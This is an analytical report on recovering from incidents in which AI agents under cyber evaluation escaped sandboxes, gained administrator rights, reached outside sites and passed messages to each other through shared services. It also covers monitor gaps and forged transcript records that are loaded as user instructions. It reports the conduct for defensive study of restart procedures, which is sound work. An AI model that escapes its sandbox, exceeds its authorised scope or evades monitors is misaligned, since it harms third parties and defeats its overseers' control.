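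Agents can get most of the tools they need without an open connection, from preinstalled software and a short list of permitted sites, both described earlier. But many evaluators would put GitHub and PyPI on that list, and the two most elaborate attacks took place there, so the proxy would also have to refuse uploads, new accounts and messages. Rules like these would have blocked Opus 4.7's attack, Mythos 5's package and most of what AISI's agents did. They might not have protected the university's server, since a request that appears only to read a page can also carry an attack.

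When a test needs open internet access, its safety depends on a monitor that can stop the agent in time. Anthropic checked how several of its monitors would have handled three of its incidents. The classifiers on its public models would have blocked all three, but they would also have reacted to the exercise's instructions before the agent did anything, which makes them useless for this kind of test. A more selective classifier from its coding product would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. Anthropic suggests that the research model's attack looked too much like a normal capture-the-flag exercise, which the classifier had instructions to allow. Anthropic's new blocking monitors, built to detect sandbox escapes, reliably caught the behaviour.

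The case for open internet access is therefore strongest for rare tests of something that cannot be simulated, with a monitor that has been given the test's scope and someone ready to respond. The case for making open access the default across thousands of unattended runs is weak. AISI has reached a similar conclusion and now requires staff to justify internet access for each evaluation.

### Counts without a rate

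The incident rates from AISI and Anthropic aren't directly comparable. AISI's 10 runs out of 122 come to about 8%, while Anthropic's first review found 6 out of 141,006, or about 0.004%, which is roughly 1,900 times lower. All of AISI's runs had internet access and involved one difficult challenge. Anthropic's total consists of runs in which a model could have obtained access, and the company doesn't say in how many the connection was open, or in how many the target had become unreachable. AISI also counted any action outside the scope of the test, while Anthropic counted break-ins.

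Even AISI's 8% depends heavily on which models it happened to test.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

At these rates, 122 runs of Mythos 5 alone would have produced about 26 runs with unsanctioned actions, and 122 runs of GPT-5.6 Sol would have produced three or four. The runs also weren't independent, because some agents used accounts that earlier agents had left behind. One agent's decision could therefore raise the count in several runs, so the usual margins of error are too narrow. AISI notes that most of the 19 actions came from a single line of activity by one agent, and says it can't yet estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

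METR could fill in some of the missing totals for Anthropic's tests, because its agreement with the company covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Those totals still wouldn't give the retailer an incident rate for its web shop test, because its agent would have a written scope, a target that stays online and perhaps a different model. Those differences should lower the risk, but testing a live system with real customers should raise it, and these incidents don't show which effect is larger.

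## Re-verification before work resumes

At 2 a.m., the agent testing the retailer's web shop copies a decoy key from the harness's settings folder, which sets off an alarm. The testers pause the run. They need the rest of the night to work out what happened, so they plan to resume at 10 p.m. Several things the run relied on may change in those 20 hours.

| What the run relied on | What may be different at 10 p.m. |
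|---|---|
| Permission | The mandate expired at 6 a.m., and the retailer may want a narrower one after the alarm |
| Ownership of the target | The shop may have moved to a new address, and another company may now be using the old one |
| Credentials | The agent may have copied keys that still work |
| Saved state | The agent's notes and transcript may contain planted instructions or false records |
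| The sandbox | The agent may have altered it, or a tester may have opened a connection while investigating |

If the testers simply let the run continue, the agent will act on the facts as they stood at 2 a.m.

### The order of a restart

Raftari recommends preserving evidence, revoking credentials and testing the correction before anyone resumes the work. For the retailer's test, a full restart could go in this order:

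1. Freeze the run, along with any other run that shares a service or credential with it.
2. Preserve the evidence by copying the disk, logs and transcript to storage the agent can't reach.
3. Revoke every credential that the agent held, found or could have read.
4. Rebuild the sandbox from a clean image instead of repairing it.
5. Check the saved state, and carry over only what the next session needs.
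6. Probe the boundary from inside the new sandbox.
7. Confirm the mandate and the ownership of each target, then renew the authorisation lease.
8. Resume, at first with someone watching.

Rebuilding destroys evidence, so the testers have to copy it first. They probe the boundary only after rebuilding, because an agent that controls the old sandbox could fake the results. The lease comes near the end because it is short and whoever issues it should have the results of the other checks. If a key may already have left the sandbox, the testers should revoke it at once, even if they are still copying the logs.

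A stop command may not stop everything. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, tested three command-line coding agents: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. In all five runs, Claude Code's stop tool reported success and removed the task from its list, but the process kept running. Gemini CLI had no tool for stopping background tasks. Only Codex CLI stopped the task properly. Testers who pause an agent through its own tools could therefore leave a scan running against the shop all day. Suspending the virtual machine from the host avoids this, but it doesn't affect programs the agent has already started on the shop's server, so the retailer has to look for those.

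Revocation should begin with keys that can issue other keys. OpenAI points out that the agents that used leftover key material to become administrators again on 19 July didn't need to keep a hidden program running, because they could make new credentials whenever they needed them.

### Sessions restored without an integrity check

When an agent's session resumes, the harness loads the saved transcript back into the model's input. Li and colleagues added a forged record to saved sessions, written in the transcript's own format. Each of the three products loaded it as a message from the user in all eight runs. The products ignored records in the wrong format but did not filter records by origin.

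In a penetration test, such a record might look like a message from the testers adding the payroll server to the scope. An enforcement point outside the agent's control would still refuse a login to that server, but an agent whose mandate exists only in its prompt would have no such protection. The agent could even forge the record itself, since Claude Code and Codex CLI could both rewrite their own transcripts in their most permissive mode. Li and colleagues don't consider this an exploit, because it requires write access to the user's files. That is fair for a coding assistant on a developer's laptop, but an offensive agent's code may well have had that access before the pause.

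In all three products, text that the agent wrote to a memory file also survived a pause and reappeared in the model's input at the next session. Deleting the file didn't remove the text, because the transcript held a copy. A scheduled task also persisted in Claude Code, although it didn't run in the test set-up. But the permission mode did not carry over, so testers who pause a run in a restrictive mode have to set it again.

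The agents also accepted a false time from a tool in all 15 runs. An enforcement point should therefore use its own clock, never the agent's report, to decide whether a lease has expired.

These tests covered one version of each product with a single model, and none of the products is a penetration-testing harness. Still, anyone who runs such a harness can easily repeat the forged-record test. To catch forged records, the harness can sign each record with a key kept outside the sandbox and reject any record whose signature doesn't match. A signature shows that the harness wrote the record, but not that the content is safe, so a genuine record of a web page with planted instructions would still pass. After an alarm, it is safer to start a new session with a short list of findings that a person has read, even though the agent will have to repeat some work.

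### Probes that must fail

Fokou (2026), in *PARALLAX*, describes an agent system that checks its own sandbox every time it starts. Parallax runs the model in one process and carries out its actions in another. Before the first call to the model, the agent's process attempts four things that a correctly configured sandbox would block:

- writing a file on the host
- reading a known file on the host
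- connecting to an unauthorised network address
- accessing the process that carries out actions

If any attempt succeeds, the system does not start. It also logs the results, which gives investigators a record of the sandbox's state at launch.

These probes take little effort to run, and the network probe would probably have detected the open connections in Irregular's tests before the models received any tasks. But the probes would not detect an indirect route like OpenAI's package service. The network controls there blocked an agent's direct connection, which is the result the network probe requires, so Parallax would have approved that network boundary.

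Testers can extend the idea by setting up their own web server and trying to make each permitted service contact it. For example, they could have the package mirror fetch a file from the server and the resolver look up its name. Any request that arrives would reveal an indirect route. This test would find only routes that ordinary requests can use, whereas OpenAI's agents exploited previously unknown flaws. The reachability graph described earlier is a better guide to routes that depend on such flaws, because it shows that a service has an internet connection even if nobody yet knows how to misuse it.

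A sandbox can also change after it starts, so it makes sense to repeat the start-up probes whenever the lease comes up for renewal. How reliably the probes detect a bad configuration is unknown, and Fokou's evaluation didn't test them. It fed 280 harmful actions directly to the component that checks actions, which blocked 277 of them under its default settings.

### Permission at the moment of use

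Suppose the agent restarts successfully at 10 p.m. with a one-hour lease. At 10:40 the retailer starts a flash sale and withdraws its permission. The lease is valid until 11, so the agent could keep attacking the shop for another 20 minutes.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Detour Is the Danger*, argue that a system should recheck permission immediately before each sensitive effect, such as changing a file or querying a private database. They compared two versions of a system that approves an agent's plans. One relied on the permission it had at the start of the session, and the other asked for the current permission before every sensitive operation. They tested both on 112 scripted operations. In each, the permission had expired, the owner had revoked it, its scope had changed, or the service that confirms permissions was unavailable. The first version refused none of these operations.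 The second refused all of them and let work continue in all 16 cases where the permission was still valid.

The first version could not detect such changes, so this result is not very surprising. It shows that the live check works, but not how often permission changes in practice. The operations also involved files, uploads, databases and payments on a local machine, not attacks.

Ma and colleagues' other experiments are better evidence that agents can't be trusted to do this check themselves. The researchers made protective steps fail, such as the scan that should come before an upload, and recorded how seven models recovered. Agents went on without the protection in 41 of the 249 runs where the failures targeted those steps. Most of the affected runs still finished the task, so a review of the results alone would have missed the problem. In a further experiment, agents planned unprotected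 operations in 68 runs even after a tool had correctly reported that the protection was missing. When software enforced the requirement, none of 576 runs lost its protection, compared with 97 of 288 without enforcement. A restart is also a recovery from a failure, so an agent might drop safeguards then too.

The guarantee holds only if every sensitive operation passes through the check and nothing changes between the check and the action. The second condition is hard to meet in offensive work, because a single command can start a scan that lasts an hour. Testers can reduce the problem by putting the live check in the gateway and having it close any open connections as soon as permission ends. They also have to decide what happens when the permission service is down. Ma and colleagues' live version blocks the operation, which is the right default for a penetration test because a short delay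 does far less harm than an unauthorised attack.

### OpenAI's first restart

OpenAI took several of the right steps in its July restart, but the restart still failed. Responders opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC on 5 July, after the package service had broken down. They took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt service was online by 01:16 the next morning, less than five and a half hours later. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

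To fix the flaw that had given agents administrator rights, OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads and blocked the vulnerable part of the service. The fix seems to have held for several days. On 9 July, agents obtained ordinary access tokens from the rebuilt service but failed to gain administrator rights with them. They gained those rights on 13 July through a different flaw.

The repair left two more basic problems in place. The service could still reach the internet, and runs could still use it to leave messages for one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the clearing of the message board as a side effect of the rebuild, and nobody had set out to close the board. The same research model also resumed work on the same set of tasks, many of which no model had ever solved.

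On 6 July, about 12 hours after the rebuild, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new service failed. OpenAI doesn't report whether anyone took this as evidence that the repair had worked, but it would have been very weak evidence. If each attempt had an independent chance *p* of success, the chance that all three failed would be (1 − *p*)³. That is still 5% when *p* is 63%, so three failures can't rule out a route that works more than half the time. The attempts also covered only a few kinds of request, and agents try something else when one kind fails. About 35 hours after the failed attempts, at 00:06 on 8 July, an agent reached a public website, and the break-in at Hugging Face followed within days.

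### The second shutdown

OpenAI's response from 20 July went much further. In the first hours, responders disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running. It moved all workloads in the affected research environment into small virtual machines and initially denied them outbound network access. It also removed the package service from that environment.

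Freezing the models took longer. By 23 July, staff had reported that all workloads using the research model's family were shut down, and OpenAI had locked away the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. On 29 July, staff found another version from the same family that had little traffic, and shut that down too. A company can only freeze the models it knows about, so the first step includes an inventory of running models.

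OpenAI then redesigned the environment, assuming that an agent may take over any single machine or service. High-risk workloads are no longer allowed direct or indirect internet access, apart from a service that supplies stored copies of web content for specific tasks. Separate firewalls enforce the rules, and controls prevent a compromised workload from changing its own network boundary. OpenAI is also developing tools that use its own models to attack these boundaries regularly. Repeated testing can catch a later configuration change that reopens a route closed at the restart, which a one-off check would miss.

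OpenAI re-enables each workload separately, subject to conditions on its environment, network access, prompt, monitoring and review. It did not automatically clear even lower-risk cyber evaluations. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that many cyber-related workloads, and many involving the company's unreleased Astra model, were still on hold until they met a tougher security standard. Eight days later, OpenAI wrote that some research workloads were "slowly resuming".

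These pauses had another cause besides the incident. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) explains that OpenAI had also stopped some training for two weeks because it had judged Astra's cyber risk to be "Critical", a level at which its own policy required a pause in development. Astra had no part in the attack on Hugging Face.

New monitoring is a condition for much of the work that has resumed. OpenAI requires a monitor on written reasoning in all training and evaluations where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, another monitor checks a model's internal activity at every token, which adds about 20% to computing costs and is mandatory for the most capable training runs.

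The most specific new rule covers when to stop. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. For the most severe alerts, the people paged are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within the next 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. OpenAI is also developing software that would end an evaluation if nobody responds.

On 19 July, the alert came at 12:03, agents read OpenAI's stored secrets at 14:43, and staff began stopping the evaluation at 17:37. Under this rule, staff would have paused the evaluation by 13:03, even if they had used the full hour for notification and review. That is 100 minutes before the agents read the secrets.

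The rule might not have changed the 27 June decision to let the evaluation continue, because staff could still dismiss a scanning alert as a false positive during a hacking test. To prevent that, OpenAI would have to count an alert as a false positive only when no agent crossed a boundary, and not just because someone has explained it.

### Anthropic's conditions

Anthropic's incidents began with open connections, so its conditions for restarting focus on checking the environment. After it found the incidents, Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and, briefly, its own evaluations. By 31 August both had resumed under new conditions.

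Before an evaluation, Anthropic asks its partners to have the model under test look for weaknesses in the sandbox. The model first studies the configuration and then tries to escape. It has instructions to stop and report if it succeeds, and people supervise it closely. The test runs without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox.

Using the model under test is sensible, because a weaker model might miss a route that the stronger one would find. The ban on internet access is also prudent, but if testers disconnect a package mirror for the escape test and reconnect it for the evaluation, they haven't tested the set-up they will use. They could instead leave the mirror running and connect it to a decoy network that imitates the internet. Raftari proposes decoy networks of this kind for experiments.

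The length of the test matters too. By the 3/*n* rule given earlier, 300 attempts without an escape would show with 95% confidence only that the escape rate is below about 1%. At a 1% rate, an evaluation of 10,000 runs would produce about 100 escapes. Anthropic recommends testing "at length" for this reason, but doesn't set a number.

Evaluators must also confirm that each task is solvable in principle, which for a practice system means having a worked solution. A task may be solvable even if no model has solved it, and such tasks are especially useful for measuring new models. A real penetration test can't meet this condition because nobody knows beforehand whether the retailer's shop has a flaw, so the agent needs a safe way to stop instead.

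Anthropic also asks for the scope instructions, sandbox check and monitor described earlier. In its own evaluations, a classifier blocks an attempted escape before the harness carries out the command, then ends the task and alerts a person. This is faster than any rule that depends on staff responding within 30 minutes, but it stops only the attempts the classifier detects.

Before resuming the evaluations, Anthropic also searched transcripts of recent internal evaluations. It found no case of a model breaking out of the company's sandbox tooling to reach forbidden outside resources, but it found several configuration mistakes that models had used. It was still fixing these when it announced that the evaluations were running again. None had led to a compromise outside the sandbox, so restarting was defensible, though a stricter procedure would have required finishing the fixes first.

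Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, then restarted them in stages, with most running again by the end of August. Some were waiting for a manual review and others for a better classifier. An earlier set of reviews missed some faults. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month, flagged more than 10% of them as faulty and required each flagged environment to pass a new review before it could return. It later found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false positives, which left flawed environments in use.

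### Evidence about the cause

Raftari proposes two general conditions for resuming work. There must be evidence that the new controls address the way the failure happened, "not merely the last observed exploit", and a supervised attack on the new boundary must have failed. The table applies the first condition to three restarts.

| Part of the cause | OpenAI, 7 July | OpenAI, after 20 July | Anthropic, August |
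|---|---|---|---|
| The flaw or mistake that opened the route | Blocked the known flaw | Removed the package service | Network check before every evaluation |
| The connection behind the route | Left in place | Barred for high-risk work | Closed by default, except to the model |
| Tasks that agents couldn't solve | No reported change | ExploitGym disabled | Check that each task is solvable |
| The model's behaviour | No reported change | Research model locked away | Investigation still under way |
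| Nobody stopping the agent in time | No reported change | 30-minute rule | Automatic blocking |

The standard would have prevented OpenAI's first restart, because OpenAI had dealt with only one part of the cause by then. This counts in the standard's favour, although Raftari wrote it with this case in mind.

This requirement is harder to apply to Anthropic, which resumed its evaluations before it understood why its models had behaved as they did. On a strict reading, the company should have waited, perhaps for months, and nobody knows whether a complete explanation is possible. On a more practical reading, operators don't have to fix every part of the cause if they reliably remove one part that the failure needed. For example, a model that tends to act recklessly can't attack a third party from a network with no outside connection. The removal has to work even against undiscovered flaws,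 so disconnecting a service is better evidence than patching it. Operators should still work on the other parts of the cause in case the disconnection fails.

An organisation may also not know about all of its failures. Nine days after Anthropic published its restart conditions, it disclosed the fourth incident, which its first search had missed. That incident involved a broken abort command, and none of the published conditions requires evaluators to check that an agent can quit.

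There is less public evidence on the second half of the standard, the supervised attack. OpenAI and Anthropic both report having attacked their own new defences, but neither has published how many attempts it made or how many succeeded. *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause* quotes a slightly more detailed account from OpenAI of an earlier restart, in which it restored limited internal access to models that can work on long tasks. OpenAI first tested new safeguards, which caught considerably more misaligned actions than the old ones, and it judged all the misses to be low severity. It then reported several weeks without any serious circumvention. That is a reasonable basis for resuming the work the test covered, but it couldn't justify other work, such as the July cyber evaluations, which ran without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products.

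### Who approves a restart

The leaders who approved OpenAI's repairs on 5 and 6 July had the authority to do so, but they didn't know what other staff had already learned about the message board. Whoever approves a restart therefore needs to see every earlier alert about the same system, including those that staff closed. For this reason, Raftari recommends a single incident commander and a shared record of evidence.

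Raftari also suggests dividing the responsibility among four named roles:

- a programme owner at the company that provides the model
- an environment owner at the organisation that runs the evaluation
- a security lead, who tests the boundary and can stop the work
- an incident lead, who preserves evidence, notifies those affected and coordinates repairs

In a small team, one person could hold several of these roles, but it would still be wise to have the restart approved by someone whose deadline doesn't depend on it.

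The approver also needs a fair summary of the checks. Raftari scores a boundary from 0 to 1 on scope, identity, network, storage, monitoring and response, and suggests taking the lowest score as the overall result:

*A* = min(*b*₁, *b*₂, …, *b*₆)

If five checks score 0.95 and storage scores 0.2 because nobody has properly examined the saved state, the average is 0.83 but the minimum is 0.2. The minimum is more useful because an agent needs only one weak point. Raftari doesn't explain how to measure the individual scores, so they could easily become guesses that look precise. A list of failed and missing checks would serve the same purpose.

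OpenAI has promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart, but it hasn't published those people's names or roles. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders, reviews safeguards and makes recommendations to the company's leadership. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees safety and security practices. Anthropic lists the checks evaluators must make but doesn't name who approves a restart.

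### What outsiders can demand

Most outside scrutiny of these restarts has been voluntary. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) describes pressure on OpenAI in the days after its disclosure. OpenAI responded by promising a technical report, and it chose its own advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to help validate the findings. None of these outsiders could delay the restart.

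The European Commission's legal powers fit this situation poorly. Under the EU's AI Act, it can demand documents and other information from companies that offer general-purpose AI models in Europe. It can evaluate those models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. If it finds a serious risk, it can ask a company to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine a company that refuses. Providers of the most capable models must also report serious incidents and possible corrective measures. The Commission could use these powers to obtain a company's restart plan and the test results behind it.

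The Act doesn't require the Commission's approval before an internal evaluation restarts. It also excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. OpenAI never intended to release the research model that led the attack on Hugging Face, so that model may fall outside the Act. The Act more clearly covers GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. The exclusion doesn't apply to testing in real-world conditions, but whether that includes a sandboxed test that reaches real companies by accident is uncertain.

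Contracts can give outsiders more direct control. Anthropic can withhold an unreleased model from an evaluator that doesn't meet its conditions. The retailer can refuse to sign a new mandate until the testers show what their agent did at 2 a.m. and what they have changed. This gives the retailer more power over its own test than any regulator appears to have over a laboratory's internal evaluations.

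### Restart procedures as an experiment

Li et al. and Ma et al. each tested a single step of a restart. No published experiment compares complete restart procedures. The companies' own restarts don't provide that comparison either, because each company changed many things at once and had no comparison group. A period without incidents afterwards wouldn't show which change had helped.

Raftari's proposed experiments, which have not yet taken place, would come closer because some agents would have a full set of controls, including checks before each run and a decision based on evidence before work resumes. Raftari predicts that the full set would prevent more outside harm than any single control, and that stop thresholds agreed in advance would shorten the time between detecting a problem and containing it.

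A test of restarts could use a practice network where one service has two hidden flaws, both leading to a decoy internet. Once an agent found one flaw, the operators would stop the run. Some teams would then restart after patching that flaw, while others would first have to show that they had removed the underlying connection to the decoy internet. The researchers would count how many agents reached the decoy internet after each kind of restart and how many days each procedure delayed the work. They could also give the approvers some restart requests with deliberate faults, such as an unrevoked key or an unexplained alert, and record how many the approvers rejected.
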